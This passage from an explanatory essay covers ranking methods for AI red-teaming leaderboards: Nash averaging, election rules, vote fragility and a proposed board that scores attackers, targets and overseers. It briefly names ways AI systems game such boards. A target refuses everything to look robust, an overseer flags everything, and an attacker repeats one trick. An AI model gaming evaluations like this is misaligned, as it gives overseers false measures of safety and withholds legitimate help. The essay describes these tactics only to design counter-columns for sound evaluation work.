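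The prediction's accuracy depends on the list of abilities, and researchers don't agree on how many there are. *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies one method for building such profiles, notes that one earlier analysis of language models found three factors and another found only one. It argues that an analysis can discover the relevant abilities only if the tests cover most of them. In KataGo's case, a profile of Go players might have included opening theory and endgame technique, but nobody would have thought to include skill at getting an opponent to form a ring.

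Conditional ratings require less theory. Organisers sort the results by language, type of task or type of attack and fit separate ratings to each group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) studied about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

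Moondra and colleagues also looked for a small set of rankings that would cover most votes, where a ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. The global ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered over 96%. High coverage is easy to reach with a set, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set fits it. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders, with large gaps between the models, would cover every decisive vote even if people had voted at random. The five rankings are useful for prediction only if something known in advance, such as the language, shows which of them applies.

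Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, although ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 independent ratings. A model that wins all of its few votes in a group gets an enormous rating there, so some of the sharper differences within languages probably reflect noise. Testing each language's ranking on votes not used to fit it would show how much of the difference is real.

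They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets them. This need not be a sign of confusion. If the favourite wins 64% of the votes for a pair, which is ordinary for two models of similar quality, the other 36% cancel an equal number, so 72% of the votes cancel.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence that prompts matter. It tested four rating systems on three sets of Arena votes. The systems predicted the winner in 61–70% of the votes that weren't draws. Draws made up 30–40% of all votes, and they were about 35% more likely on very easy prompts and on prompts with an objective answer. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was. The systems predicted slightly better when they ignored draws than when they treated them as evidence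 that two models were equal.

If every attacker on a leaderboard achieves a test goal, or none does, that goal doesn't help rank them. When 90 of 100 goals are too easy or too hard to separate the attackers, the ranking depends on the other ten. Organisers should therefore report how many goals some attackers achieved and others did not.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, Balduzzi and colleagues' method for keeping copies from distorting the scores, treats the table as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses an attacker and wants the attack to succeed, while the other chooses a target and wants it to fail. Each player can choose at random, giving some options a higher probability than others. As in Nash clustering, the method finds the most even equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. An attacker's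 score is its average success rate, with each target weighted by the probability that the second player chooses it.

The table below uses the generalist and specialist from earlier, plus a steady attacker who succeeds 30% of the time against every target. Target 4 is a copy of target 3.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 (copy) | Plain average without copy | Plain average with copy | Nash average, both cases |
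|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Specialist | 5 | 5 | 70 | 70 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 36.1 |
| Steady | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Nash weight without copy | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | – | | | |
| Nash weight with copy | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | | | |

To find the weights, let y be the total weight on targets 1 and 2. The generalist then scores 60y + 10(1 − y) and the specialist scores 5y + 70(1 − y). The second player minimizes the higher of these two scores by making them equal, which gives y = 60/115, or about 0.52. When the copy is added, targets 3 and 4 share the weight that target 3 had alone, so no attacker's score changes, whereas in the plain average the copy moves the specialist from last place to first.

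Nash averaging solves the problem of copies but doesn't show which attacker to choose. The generalist and the specialist tie at 36.1, although their success rates on target 3 differ by 60 percentage points.

The method also depends heavily on the hardest targets. If the board included one target that nobody could break, the second player would always choose it, and every attacker would score zero. Lanctot and colleagues found less extreme cases in real data. Out of 54 Atari games, Nash averaging gave weight to only four, and adding a human and a random player to the eight original programs changed three of the four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it gave weight to two. Most of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

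Small changes in the data can also shift scores suddenly. In a three-player example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the players tie until a slight change in the results makes one dominant. Another player's score then drops at once from level with the leader's to a log-odds of −1.5, or an 18% chance of beating the leader. Organisers who update a leaderboard every week would have trouble explaining such a drop to the people who run the affected model.

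### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter. A leaderboard would rank attackers by their success against each target, then combine the rankings with an election rule. This avoids putting different kinds of scores on one scale. Attackers can be ranked on getting one target to leak passwords and another to write malicious code, even if nobody can say how many leaked passwords equal one malicious program.

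Some rules always choose the attacker who beats each rival on a majority of targets, if there is one. Some ensure that adding near-copies of an attacker doesn't change who wins. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which has both properties and identifies groups of competitors who beat one another in a loop. On the Atari data, all nine rules they tried ranked the same program first. When rules do disagree, organisers at least have to state which property they care about.

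The voting rules also predicted results reasonably well. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Three of the rules made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but another, the Borda count, made significantly more. The best was Copeland's rule, which scores each player by the number of opponents they beat more often than not.

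Voting protects against copied attackers, but each copied target still adds a vote. In the example above, the generalist ranks higher on targets 1 and 2 and the specialist ranks higher on target 3, so the generalist wins by two votes to one. Adding target 4 ties the vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because ignoring copies would also stop organisers from giving important tasks extra weight. An organiser who knows that two targets are nearly the same can give each half a vote.

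Votes ignore margins, which is a more serious loss for red-teaming. A target on which one attacker succeeds 70% of the time and another 10% counts no more than one on which they succeed 0.7% and 0.5% of the time. On very robust targets, such small differences are often due to chance.

### How few results can change the leader

Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader in one set of Arena votes by reversing three votes. Other data sets needed more reversals, with 25 among 29,849 votes on image questions and 46 among 3,355 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings. Making the new order statistically clear, with no overlap between the two models' margins of error, took about 13 times as many changes on average. Removing an influential model can also reorder many of the others, so a leaderboard may shift when its organisers retire an old entry.

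Attack leaderboards are especially vulnerable to judging errors, because somebody has to decide which attacks count. If two attackers each make 1,000 attempts and succeed 310 and 306 times, changing five verdicts can reverse their order. A judging model that wrongly flags even a few per cent of answers makes far more than five mistakes, so organisers should have people check a sample of each attacker's verdicts.

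The simplest remedy is to give attackers the same rank when their results are too close to separate. Readers might then see four attackers tied for first, and would have to look at other columns to choose among them.

### What a single number does well

A single rating is still useful. It is easy to produce and read, fairly stable, and can give concrete predictions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts a model's index into an expected score. A red-teaming leaderboard could likewise show how often an attacker with a given general score breaks each target.

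Leaderboards with more columns also make selective quoting easier. Suppose 20 equally good attackers compete on a board with six independent columns. By luck alone, about five of them will come first in at least one column, and each can advertise itself as the leading attacker, whereas a single column would produce only one leader.

Adding columns to a leaderboard creates more ways to game it. A target can improve its defence score by refusing everything, and an overseer can improve its detection score by flagging everything. An attacker can raise its count of successes by submitting the same trick repeatedly. These problems are manageable if each column is paired with another whose score gets worse when someone games the first.

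### A minimum design

A useful board could keep a single headline number for each attacker, target and overseer, provided it published a few other columns beside it.

| Entry | Main column | Column that exposes gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Success rate with a fixed number of attempts per goal | Number of distinct weaknesses found, counting variations once |
| Target | Share of attacks resisted | Share of harmless requests completed |
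| Overseer | Share of failures caught | Share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged |

The leaderboard should give a margin of error for each figure and show each model's general capability score in the same row. The organisers should publish the full attacker–target table as a file, so developers can look for attackers who do well against systems similar to their own.

A leaderboard for attackers could reasonably start with twelve targets from at least four developers, all facing the same attackers under the same rules. Two more targets should stay secret until the round ends and then be replaced, which makes it harder to train an attacker for the test. With 20 automated attackers and 50 attempts per pairing, the twelve public targets require 12,000 attempts. People can't make that many, so a human version would have to assign targets at random and publish only each person's average and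 the weaknesses they found.

The essential check is whether the published score predicts success on a target that played no part in calculating it:

1. Leave out one target, along with every other target from the same developer, because attacks transfer especially well between related models.
2. Calculate each attacker's score from the remaining targets.
3. Correlate those scores with the attackers' success on the target left out.
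4. Record how far the top-scoring attacker falls short of the attacker who actually did best on it.
5. Repeat for every target, then do the same with the general capability score.

The fourth step is to measure how much a developer would lose by relying on the leaderboard. In the Nash averaging example, a developer who relied on scores from targets 1 and 2 would choose the generalist for target 3 and lose 60 percentage points.

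Even a score that perfectly predicted attackers' true success rates on a target would not reach a correlation of 1 with their measured success rates. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, measurement noise from 50 attempts per attacker limits the correlation to about 0.92. Testing on a single target also can't establish how well a score predicts success, because with 20 attackers, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about 0.2 to 0.8.

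Comparing the two scores across all twelve targets is more informative. If both scores were equally good predictors, the attack score would do better on ten or more targets only about 2% of the time, assuming the targets are independent. Targets from the same developer probably aren't independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher. If the attack score doesn't predict better than the general score on this test, the organisers can save the cost of 12,000 attempts and publish only the general score.
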